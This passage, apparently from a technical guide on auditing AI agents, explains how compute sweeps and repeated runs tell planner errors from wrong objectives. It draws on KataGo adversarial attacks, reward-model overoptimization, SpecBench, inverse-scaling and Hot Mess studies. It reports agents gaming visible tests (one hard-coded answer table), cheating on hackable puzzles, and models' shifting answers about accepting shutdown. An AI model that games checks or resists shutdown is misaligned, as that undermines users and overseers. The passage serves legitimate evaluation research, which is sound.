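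KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: newer KataGo networks that had trained on more ring positions, a network they put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work by the research institute FAR.AI.

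| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest KataGo network of 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Same network | 1 million | 82% |
| Same network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
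| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Within each network, more search reduced the adversary's success but did not eliminate it. The differences between networks are harder to interpret, because the researchers trained a separate adversary for each newer network and these adversaries varied in strength. Some of the figures also come from few games, and the 17.5% is based on only 40.

Search corrected some weaknesses much better than others. One adversary beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo expected to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that illegal. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer described this as a blind spot only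 two or three moves long, which is why search fixes it more easily than the ring. The developer also found that changing the repetition rule didn't change the network's raw outputs, which is direct evidence that the network had not learned when the rule matters.

The same developer thinks KataGo has trouble with rings because they rarely occur when it plays itself, so the network gets too little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over. The developer had earlier suspected the usual network design, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches. The vision transformer doesn't work that way and was still beaten, which counts against that theory. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the original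 adversary, it cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But recorded games can't adapt to the new network, and every earlier defence looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

The newest official network in the table dates from May 2024. KataGo has improved since then, and another very strong network was announced on its site in April 2026, so the win rates in the table shouldn't be applied to current versions. But there is no good reason to assume that greater strength has removed the weakness. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether a specialised adversary would still win.

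### Planners that maximise something else

One proposed cure for planners that give up too early on good routes is to reward them for keeping their options open. Maximum-entropy tree search, or MENTS, does this by adding a bonus to the reward at every step:

reward + α × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the planner spreads its choices among the available actions, and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. On the original ten-junction street, the bonus helps MENTS quickly find the reward of 1 at the end.

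MENTS also uses the bonus to decide which action to recommend. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that MENTS provably converges to the solution of this altered objective at an exponential rate. Painter and colleagues show that this solution can be the wrong action under the original reward.

Their example is the same street with one change: the end now pays 0.5 instead of 1. The best choice is clearly the first exit, which pays 0.9. MENTS instead values a junction at

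α ln Σ exp(Q/α)

where Q is the value of each option and the sum covers all the options there. With α = 1, carrying on past the first junction is worth

ln(e^0.5 + e^0 + e^0.1 + … + e^0.8) ≈ 2.74

Most of that value comes from the number of possible endings. Even if all ten remaining endings had zero reward, the formula would still give ln 10, or about 2.3. Since 2.74 is more than 0.9, MENTS continues. If it applies the same rule at every later junction, it gets 0.5, which is 0.4 less than the 0.9 it could have had. More rollouts only make it more likely to choose this way.

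A lower temperature can fix this. Painter and colleagues prove that MENTS converges to the best action if α is no more than

Δ / (3H ln A)

where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap between the values of two actions in the same situation, H is the number of steps and A is the number of actions. For this street the limit is about 0.005, roughly 200 times lower than the setting that failed, although a somewhat higher temperature may also work. But on the original street, a low temperature left MENTS exploring too little to find the end. An engineer would have to know something about where the rewards are before choosing a temperature.

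An auditor can easily misdiagnose this fault. The reward function is correct and scores the first exit above the route the agent took. If the auditor uses that function as R, Ng's test will indicate a search error, and the obvious repair is to allow more rollouts, which won't help. But R here is the reward plus the entropy bonus. Anyone who reads only the reward function will miss the bonus, because it is in the code that passes values up the tree.

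The fix is to let the bonus affect where the planner searches but not what it recommends. Painter and colleagues give two algorithms that do this. Boltzmann Tree Search picks actions at random during the search, favouring those with higher values, but computes the values from the original reward alone. Decaying Entropy Tree Search guides exploration with an entropy bonus, which normally fades as the search goes on, but bases its recommendation on the original reward. For both algorithms, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts at any fixed temperature, though the proof does not give usable values for the constants.

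## What does giving the agent more compute reveal?

At a high temperature, the MENTS planner becomes more likely to choose a bad route as it gets more rollouts. If its only problem were a lack of time, more rollouts would lead it to choose better routes. An auditor who controls an agent's compute can look for this difference by running the agent on the same task with a range of compute budgets and scoring its behavior under both R and U.

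### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

The method works best on planners that can return an answer whenever someone stops them. Dean and Boddy (1988) called these anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their example is a robot that must recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so the robot sometimes has much less time than usual. A procedure that needs a fixed time to finish is useless whenever it gets less. An anytime algorithm always has a current best answer, its answers improve in a well-behaved way as it runs, and the robot can pause and resume it with almost no overhead. Monte Carlo tree search fits this description because it can stop after any rollout and recommend the action that looks best so far.

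A performance profile is a curve or table that shows how the quality of a planner's output depends on the compute it was allowed. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. The output of a "one-shot" procedure has no value until a certain time, when it reaches its full value. Other profiles rise in a straight line, rise to a ceiling, or show diminishing returns, where the curve never gets steeper. Rollouts tend to have diminishing returns. With two streets and rewards between 0 and 1, the 95% cap on the planner's loss is 0.35 for 50 rollouts per street, 0.17 for 200 and 0.09 for 800, so halving the cap takes four times as many rollouts.

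Drawing a profile requires a way to measure the quality of the output. People often assume that quality improves monotonically, meaning that more compute never makes the output worse. A planner can guarantee this under R if it scores plans exactly and keeps the best one it has found, but it can't guarantee it under U, which it never calculates.

Profiles also depend on the input. Five hundred rollouts may be enough in a village but far too few in a city, and a profile averaged over both doesn't describe either accurately. An auditor therefore needs a profile for the kind of task that went wrong, and preferably for that exact task.

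A complex agent given more compute may not use it for planning. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys systems built from several anytime algorithms, which have to share the available time. If a delivery agent uses all its extra time to read camera images, its route planner has no more time than before. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001) deals with systems that use a profile prepared in advance to decide when to stop computing. Such an agent may leave most of a larger compute allowance unused. An auditor should record how much compute each component used as well as how much the agent was allowed.

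### Running a compute sweep

In a compute sweep, the auditor changes only the compute budget and keeps the objective, world model, instructions and task fixed. Because returns diminish, it makes sense to double the budget at each step, for example going from 100 rollouts to 6,400 in six steps. At each level, the auditor runs the agent many times with new random numbers, scores every output under both R and U, and plots a separate curve for each score.

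Plotting only the difference between the scores can mislead. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this difference depends on each scale's units and zero point. If R gave every route 50 extra points, the gap would look large, but the agent would make the same choices.

The R curve should show the chosen plan's real value under R, not the planner's estimate of it. A planner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Suppose two streets are identical and each rollout earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. After one rollout of each, the higher estimate is 0.75 on average, although both streets are worth 0.5. More rollouts bring that estimate down towards 0.5, so an auditor who plotted estimates would see the curve fall even though the planner was getting more accurate.

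Thinking time should not count against the agent unless the auditor wants to measure the effect of delay. If the delivery agent spends ten extra minutes planning while the customer waits, U may fall even though the route is better. Pausing the simulated clock during planning avoids this.

An auditor can also easily make the task harder by accident. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on three puzzle games in which the researchers had left ways to cheat. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. In Wordle, the researchers raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses. An auditor who cuts the number of actions an agent may take makes the task harder in much the same way, and could mistake the effect of a harder task for an effect of less planning.

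### What the curves should look like

Suppose the delivery agent's planner finds the detour, then the safe route, then the shortcut, and keeps whichever route so far scores best on the agent's own objective. The table compares the actual agent with one whose R equals U.

| Budget | Actual agent's route | Score by R | Score by U | Route if R matched U | Score by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Detour | 5 | 4 | Detour | 4 |
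| Medium | Safe route | 8 | 10 | Safe route | 10 |
| Large | Shortcut | 9 | 2 | Safe route | 10 |

The two agents behave identically until their compute budget is large enough for them to find the shortcut. An auditor who stopped at the medium budget would see both scores rising and wrongly conclude that the agent had only needed more compute.

Once the actual agent switches to the shortcut, the auditor can run Ng's Optimization Verification test, using the safe route that the same agent took with less compute as the reference behaviour. The safe route is better by U but scores lower by R, so R ranks the two routes in the wrong order. This is useful when nobody has solved the task, because the compute sweep can supply the reference.

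Each of the basic faults should leave a different pattern:

- Search noise makes runs differ from one another at small budgets. As the budget grows, they increasingly agree, and the average score under R rises.
- A compute limit makes both scores rise when the auditor relaxes it. The rise can be sudden. If the shortcut's advantage only shows up on the sixth street, a planner that looks ahead street by street gains nothing from a fourth or fifth street of lookahead.
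- A wrong objective lets the score under R go on rising while the score under U stalls or falls.

The averages can hide how this happens. Suppose that at a budget between medium and large, half of the runs find the shortcut. The average score is then 8.5 under R and 6 under U, although each run is worth either 10 or 2 to the company. Scores under U also vary more between runs than they did at the medium budget, even though the planner is searching better. The auditor should therefore plot individual runs as well as averages.

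A rising U curve doesn't show that the objective is right either. If the route that scores highest on R scored 7 on U, better search would raise the company's U from 4 to 7 but no further, still 3 short of the safe route. The auditor has to compare U's plateau with a good reference.

### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Researchers have studied these curves most closely for best-of-N sampling, where N is the budget and R is a reward model's score. Huang and colleagues' bound, C/N + ε√N, allows performance to improve at first and then get worse as N grows.

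Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, in the role of U. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the gold model.

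They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the language model's ordinary answers. For best-of-N they used

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of this quantity, the average gain under U followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if U peaks at 19 candidates, where the KL divergence is about 2, the formula predicts that all the gain will be gone at about 8,100 candidates, where it is 8. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates and then checked that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

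Ordinary random error in R would not cause this fall. If R is U plus independent noise that is bounded or normally distributed, selecting for R also selects for U, only less efficiently. If U and the noise are both normally distributed and vary equally, half of the apparent gain is a real gain in U. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their reward models must have had some other form. A stall in U could therefore come from ordinary noise, but a clear fall suggests that R overrates particular kinds of bad answer, or at least that its errors are occasionally very large.

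*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model on R instead of selecting among its answers, used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same effect. But plots of the gold score against the small model's score looked similar for the two methods. An auditor comparing different planners can likewise plot U directly against R, since rollouts from different planners may not be comparable.

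A small fault in R is enough to cause the fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each answer by its rank u under R, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The answer that best-of-N selects has rank u with probability density N u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. Suppose, for example, that U equals an answer's rank under R, except that the top 5% are worthless.

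| Candidates | Chance of selecting a worthless answer | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

R is perfectly accurate for 95% of answers here, and a spot check of ordinary outputs would probably find little wrong with it.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves for U: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem that best-of-N can produce at most one turning point, whatever the true reward, is too general. If U were u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, so that quality dipped among the top few percent of answers and recovered at the very top, average U would be 0.47 with one candidate, 0.70 with six, 0.29 with 200 and 0.91 with 10,000. An auditor can reasonably expect at most one turning point when quality changes direction only once as R increases. An auditor who doesn't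 know whether this is the case should not assume that the last trend in a sweep will continue.

### Changing the score and keeping the search

More recent work has measured U by whether the answer is correct, which is better evidence than a second reward model's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block had a small open language model answer questions from three test sets and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 candidate answers. They then repeated the selection, subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. To calculate the penalty, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

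| Test set | Reward model: best accuracy | Reward model: accuracy at 512 | With penalty: best accuracy | With penalty: accuracy at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The language model and the number of candidates were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the score. Rescoring is therefore a good follow-up when U falls during a sweep. The auditor keeps the agent's candidates and selects among them with a different score. If the decline goes away, the original score caused it. Selecting with U itself, where possible, shows the most that any score could have achieved with those candidates.

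The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K but less on the other two sets, perhaps because Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and selecting only for typical answers gave the best result, with 22.1% correct at 512 candidates.

How much search a learned score can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed, that the gain under U is at most

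σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons used to train the score, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit, no matter how it uses the data. For best-of-N, K grows roughly as ln N, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

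They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain under U closely followed √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. An auditor who can retrain the score on more comparisons can also check whether the peak in U becomes higher and moves to a larger budget. If it does, the old score was the limiting factor.

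### Sweeps on coding agents

Programming tasks give an auditor a convenient R and U. An agent often works until its program passes the tests it can see (R), while the user wants a program that works in general (U). *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in 30 tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination, without adding requirements beyond the written specification.

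A search program repeatedly asked a language model to improve the code. Two of the three search strategies used the visible test score to choose which version to keep or develop. Nearly all agents finished with almost perfect visible scores. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores persisted with more steps, and the largest gaps often grew.

One run on a C compiler task closely resembles the delivery example. The search first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. If the compute budget had run out before the search produced the table, the user would have received the genuine compiler.

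But most of the gaps did not come from tricks like this. In a typical case, a database program handled each command on its own but failed on queries that combined commands. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests may have left out something the user cared about, or the model may have been unable to build a program whose parts worked together.

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They added combined-feature tests to the visible set, which brought R closer to U. On the database task the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, so the missing tests were a large part of the problem. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, so on those tasks the agent needed something besides a corrected score.

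Compute can also go into revising an agent's instructions. Wahi reports on a system that looked for defects and explained its decisions to an automated judge. A revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The precision of the defect reports stayed the same, so R rose while U stalled.

More selection on an imperfect score does not always produce more cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), researchers selected successive agents by a numerical grade, then tested them on programming tasks that the grade had not covered. Later agents cheated less often on those tasks. The researchers could not tell which changes caused this, but the result is a reason to measure U at each budget instead of assuming that it will eventually drop.

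### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

For language models that reason in text before they answer, the obvious way to vary compute is to change the number of reasoning tokens. More reasoning usually helps, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which it lowered performance. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiments show how U can fall as reasoning increases without any obvious conflict between R and U.

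In one task, irrelevant statistics surround a trivial question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to about 85–90% with long reasoning. It often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. On the same questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

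Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. When Gema and colleagues included 16 example students with their grades, the predictions followed study time at every reasoning budget.

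It would be odd to say that a model that miscounts two pieces of fruit is pursuing the wrong objective. The extra compute changed which information the model used. Reasoning text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so a larger reasoning budget can change the information the model uses as well as the quality of its search.

How the auditor varies the length also matters. In Gema and colleagues' controlled test, the prompt named a budget and used words such as "think harder". Models generally wrote more when asked to, but not in proportion to the request. In their natural test, the prompt gave no budget, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in the natural test.

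The natural version is weaker evidence that length causes errors. Sorting answers to the same question keeps the question's difficulty constant, but a model that starts off confused may both write more and get the answer wrong. The controlled version avoids this problem by setting the budget in advance, but it changes the instructions, and a model told to think harder may reasonably infer that the question is difficult. Gema and colleagues also tried a version that told models they did not have to use the whole budget. An auditor who can limit tokens in the software, without mentioning the limit in the prompt, avoids giving the model this hint.

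Performance doesn't always move in one direction as compute increases. On logic puzzles with controlled reasoning budgets, Claude Opus 4 improved with some reasoning, got worse with more, and then recovered. An auditor who tested only two budgets could have seen an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on which two they picked.

### Telling the explanations apart

The main patterns each have more than one possible cause, and a further measurement can usually narrow them down.

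| Pattern in the sweep | Possible causes | Added measurement |
|---|---|---|
| R and U both level off below a known reference | Search trap, fixed lookahead, or a wrong objective | Score the reference under R, then start the search partway along it |
| R rises and U falls | Wrong objective | Select among the same candidates with a different score |
| R and U both fall | Lookahead pathology or distraction | Try a different search method, or remove irrelevant information |
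| U falls and R is unknown | Wrong objective, distraction, or a changed reading of the task | Vary the distractions and examples at every budget |

A plateau is especially easy to misread, because a planner can be stuck in a search trap that no practical compute budget would overcome. If Ng's test suggests that the search is at fault, the auditor can start the search partway along the reference route, past the difficult part, to see whether the planner can finish from there.

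The biggest difficulty with language models is the missing R curve. Nobody can read off the score that a model assigns to its own answers, so the auditor has only the U curve and has to learn the rest by changing the task. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) shows how to do this for distraction. It compares answers of different lengths to the same questions, with and without misleading material in the prompt. On two of four benchmarks, longer answers were better without the misleading material and worse with it, so an auditor could attribute the reversal to that material. On the other two, longer answers were worse in both cases, so something else was contributing.

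Removing distractions doesn't always separate planner error from a wrong objective, because material that distracts a model can also give it an opportunity to pursue a wrong objective. For example, deleting an irrelevant file of test answers would stop the bad behavior whether the agent was confused by the file or was trying to copy from it. To tell these apart, an auditor can replace the file with an equally long and irrelevant one that contains nothing worth copying. If accuracy still falls as reasoning gets longer, distraction is the better explanation.

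Familiar wording can also distract a model. Gema and colleagues disguised simple counting questions as famous puzzles. One gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the famous puzzle instead. In the controlled version, adding irrelevant statements tended to make models more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. An auditor who only removed irrelevant text could have made these errors worse, so it helps to reword the question as well.

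It also helps to give the model examples of correct answers, as in the grades task. They show that the model can use the right information throughout its reasoning, which makes a limit on its ability a less likely explanation for the error. They don't prove that it had the right objective all along, because they also tell it more about what the user wants.

The hardest case is when longer reasoning seems to change the model's preferences. Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how they would feel about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning budget increased. o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71–72%. These results are hard to interpret because the questions had no distractors to remove and there was no separate R to plot.

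Longer reasoning may have brought out a preference that Claude Sonnet 4 already had, or it may have built up a reflective character whose answers follow from the preceding text. The model's responses often included doubts about whether the preference was real or simulated. The results are also only answers to multiple-choice questions. An auditor would have to repeat the sweep on tasks where staying switched on conflicts with the user's goal, and score what the model does, to learn whether the extra reasoning changes what it pursues.

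## What does repeating the same task reveal?

A simpler experiment than a compute sweep, which varies how much planning an agent can do, is to run the agent again from the same starting point without changing anything and check whether it fails in the same way. This works even on language models whose own objective nobody can read. Repeated runs tell an auditor a good deal about a failure, but they don't reliably show whether the planner or the objective caused it. Search noise varies from run to run and can make a failure come and go, but a wrong objective can also produce an intermittent failure. Similarly, a failure that recurs every time can come from the planner rather than the objective.

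### Splitting error into bias and variance

Score a run 1 if the agent passes the task and 0 if it fails, so that the target is always 1. If the agent passes on a share p of its runs, its average squared distance from the target is 1 − p. This error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target. Variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times, but in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues repeat the task with one trained model. They define error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error.

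Suppose agent A passes each of ten tasks 70% of the time, while agent B always passes seven of them and always fails the other three.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

For pass/fail results, error-incoherence is the chance that the agent passes when it reruns the task from a randomly chosen failed run. Rerunning would turn 70% of A's failures into passes, but none of B's.

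On a single task, error-incoherence is the pass rate. An agent that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99, so a high figure may only mean that the agent rarely fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the pass rate on each task. It gives 0.16 for A and 1 for B, and it treats a 90% pass rate and a 10% pass rate as equally consistent, at 0.64. This measure suits an auditor who wants to know how repeatable an agent's results are, while error-incoherence is more useful for working out what kind of failure has already occurred.

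Real agents also differ in this way, though less sharply than A and B. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, running each task three times. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash both succeeded on about 59% of runs, but qwen3.7-max passed all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and gemini-3.5-flash on 42.5%. At that success rate, an agent like A would pass all three runs on 21% of tasks and an agent like B on 59%.

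### How many repeats are enough

Three failures in a row don't show that an agent always fails, because an agent that passes 60% of the time will still fail three times running in about 6% of cases. After 30 straight failures, an auditor can be fairly confident that the pass rate is below 10%. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question because their averages stabilized at about that number. They warn that the estimate for an individual question may not have stabilized by then, so an auditor investigating one incident may need more than 30 runs.

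With few runs, the formula also understates the variance, by a third for three runs and by about 3% for 30. This matters for *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), which analysed three runs of each of 22 models on 108 realistic tool-using tasks. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% passed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Lee argues, correctly for the mixed group, that many agents fail at tasks they are able to do. But the combinations that always failed account for 85% of all failed runs, so rerunning a failure on that benchmark would rarely have helped. Lee's counts imply an error-incoherence of about 0.10 after correcting for the small number of runs (0.07 without the correction).

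Each repeat also has to start from the same conditions. If the first run edits a database, the auditor has to restore it before the second, along with anything else the agent can change. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) solves this with simulated tools that always return the same response to the same request, which leaves the model as the only source of variation. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next token, does not guarantee identical runs. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) notes that the way providers batch requests and spread them across machines still introduces differences.

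### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related attitudes such as a wish to survive. For the software repairs, they scored each unit test in each run as 1 or 0 and applied the formula above. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula for probabilities, and they asked the leading models to give a probability for each option so that they could express doubt. They posed each GPQA and MMLU question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers for each set, so some of the variance on those questions reflects changes in the prompt.

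Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. They grouped questions by how long a model reasoned on average and found that errors were more incoherent in the groups with longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample. They picked that example for its unusually high variance, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't infer a preference about being disconnected from a single answer.

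Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. But a higher error rate alone would not explain it, because not all error is variance. If agent A's pass rate fell from 70% to 40% on every task, its error would double but its error-incoherence would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. They found the same for software repairs that took more actions than the median.

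This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Long answers to those questions would vary more no matter which model wrote them. Early confusion could also cause both the length and the scatter, as it could in Gema and colleagues' natural test.

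The experiments with reasoning budgets suggest that length is partly a symptom of the scatter rather than its cause. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because they gave models more chance to catch their own mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long answers. If extra reasoning caused the scatter, larger budgets should have increased it. An auditor can therefore treat an unusually long run as a warning sign without concluding that a tighter budget would have prevented the failure.

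### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy MMLU questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell at least as fast as variance, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

The paper's abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. A critic objects in a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The criticism had some effect, and Hägele and colleagues now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence in their summary. One of them also conceded, in a comment under the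 post, that the word "incoherence", which an earlier abstract used alone, had confused readers. The current paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

Other evidence suggests that larger models make more consistent errors, at least on short factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 gave the same wrong answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions.

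The strongest evidence for growing incoherence comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The network reads its current position as a string of digits and predicts the next move. They ran each network for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

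That conclusion seems too strong. The small networks probably missed the target because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they had a different target, and the forum post makes the same objection. The networks also always output the most probable digit, so a second run from the same point would have repeated the first exactly. The experiment therefore measures variance between starting points, which reflects errors that depend on the situation. An auditor who reran one failed task would see the same error every time.

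### Using an ensemble as a test

If an auditor averages the outputs of E independent runs, the variance falls to 1/E of its original size and the bias stays the same. With agent A's figures, averaging seven runs would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.03 and the error from 0.30 to 0.12. No number of runs would bring the error below 0.09, the squared bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E pattern by averaging the probabilities that o4-mini gave to GPQA answers across up to 32 samples.

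Most agents don't produce probabilities, but if the runs end in comparable answers, the auditor can take a majority vote. Suppose A gives the right answer to a question on 70% of runs. A vote of three runs is then right at least 78% of the time, and a vote of 21 at least 97%. B's score stays at 70% however many runs the auditor includes. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the right answer appears on 30% of runs and the same wrong answer on the rest, a vote of three is right only 22% of the time.

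When voting repairs a failure, the agent's most common answer was right, and the failed run departed from its usual behaviour. Unlike best-of-N sampling, voting doesn't use R to choose among the outputs, so enlarging the ensemble doesn't increase selection for answers that a faulty score overrates. If quality improves with more votes but declines with more best-of-N candidates, the score used for selection is probably at fault.

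Voting across repeated runs has improved accuracy less for agents than for models answering in one step. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through documents. A vote of three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on single-step reasoning. Many of the errors were too consistent for voting to remove. On 61% of the questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong, its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. The figure was 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained most from voting.

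Agreement was more useful as a filter. Three of the four models were right 87–88% of the time when they answered only if all three runs agreed, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Under the same rule, the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right just 73% of the time. Agreement is therefore a reason to be more confident in an answer, but it is far from proof.

An auditor faced with a consistent failure can also try the task on a different model. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6%. If a second model succeeds, the task was possible, but this doesn't show whether the first model lacked knowledge, planned badly or pursued a different objective.

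### Why bias is not the same as a wrong objective

Each kind of fault can produce either pattern, as the delivery agent shows:

| | Fails on every run | Fails on some runs |
|---|---|---|
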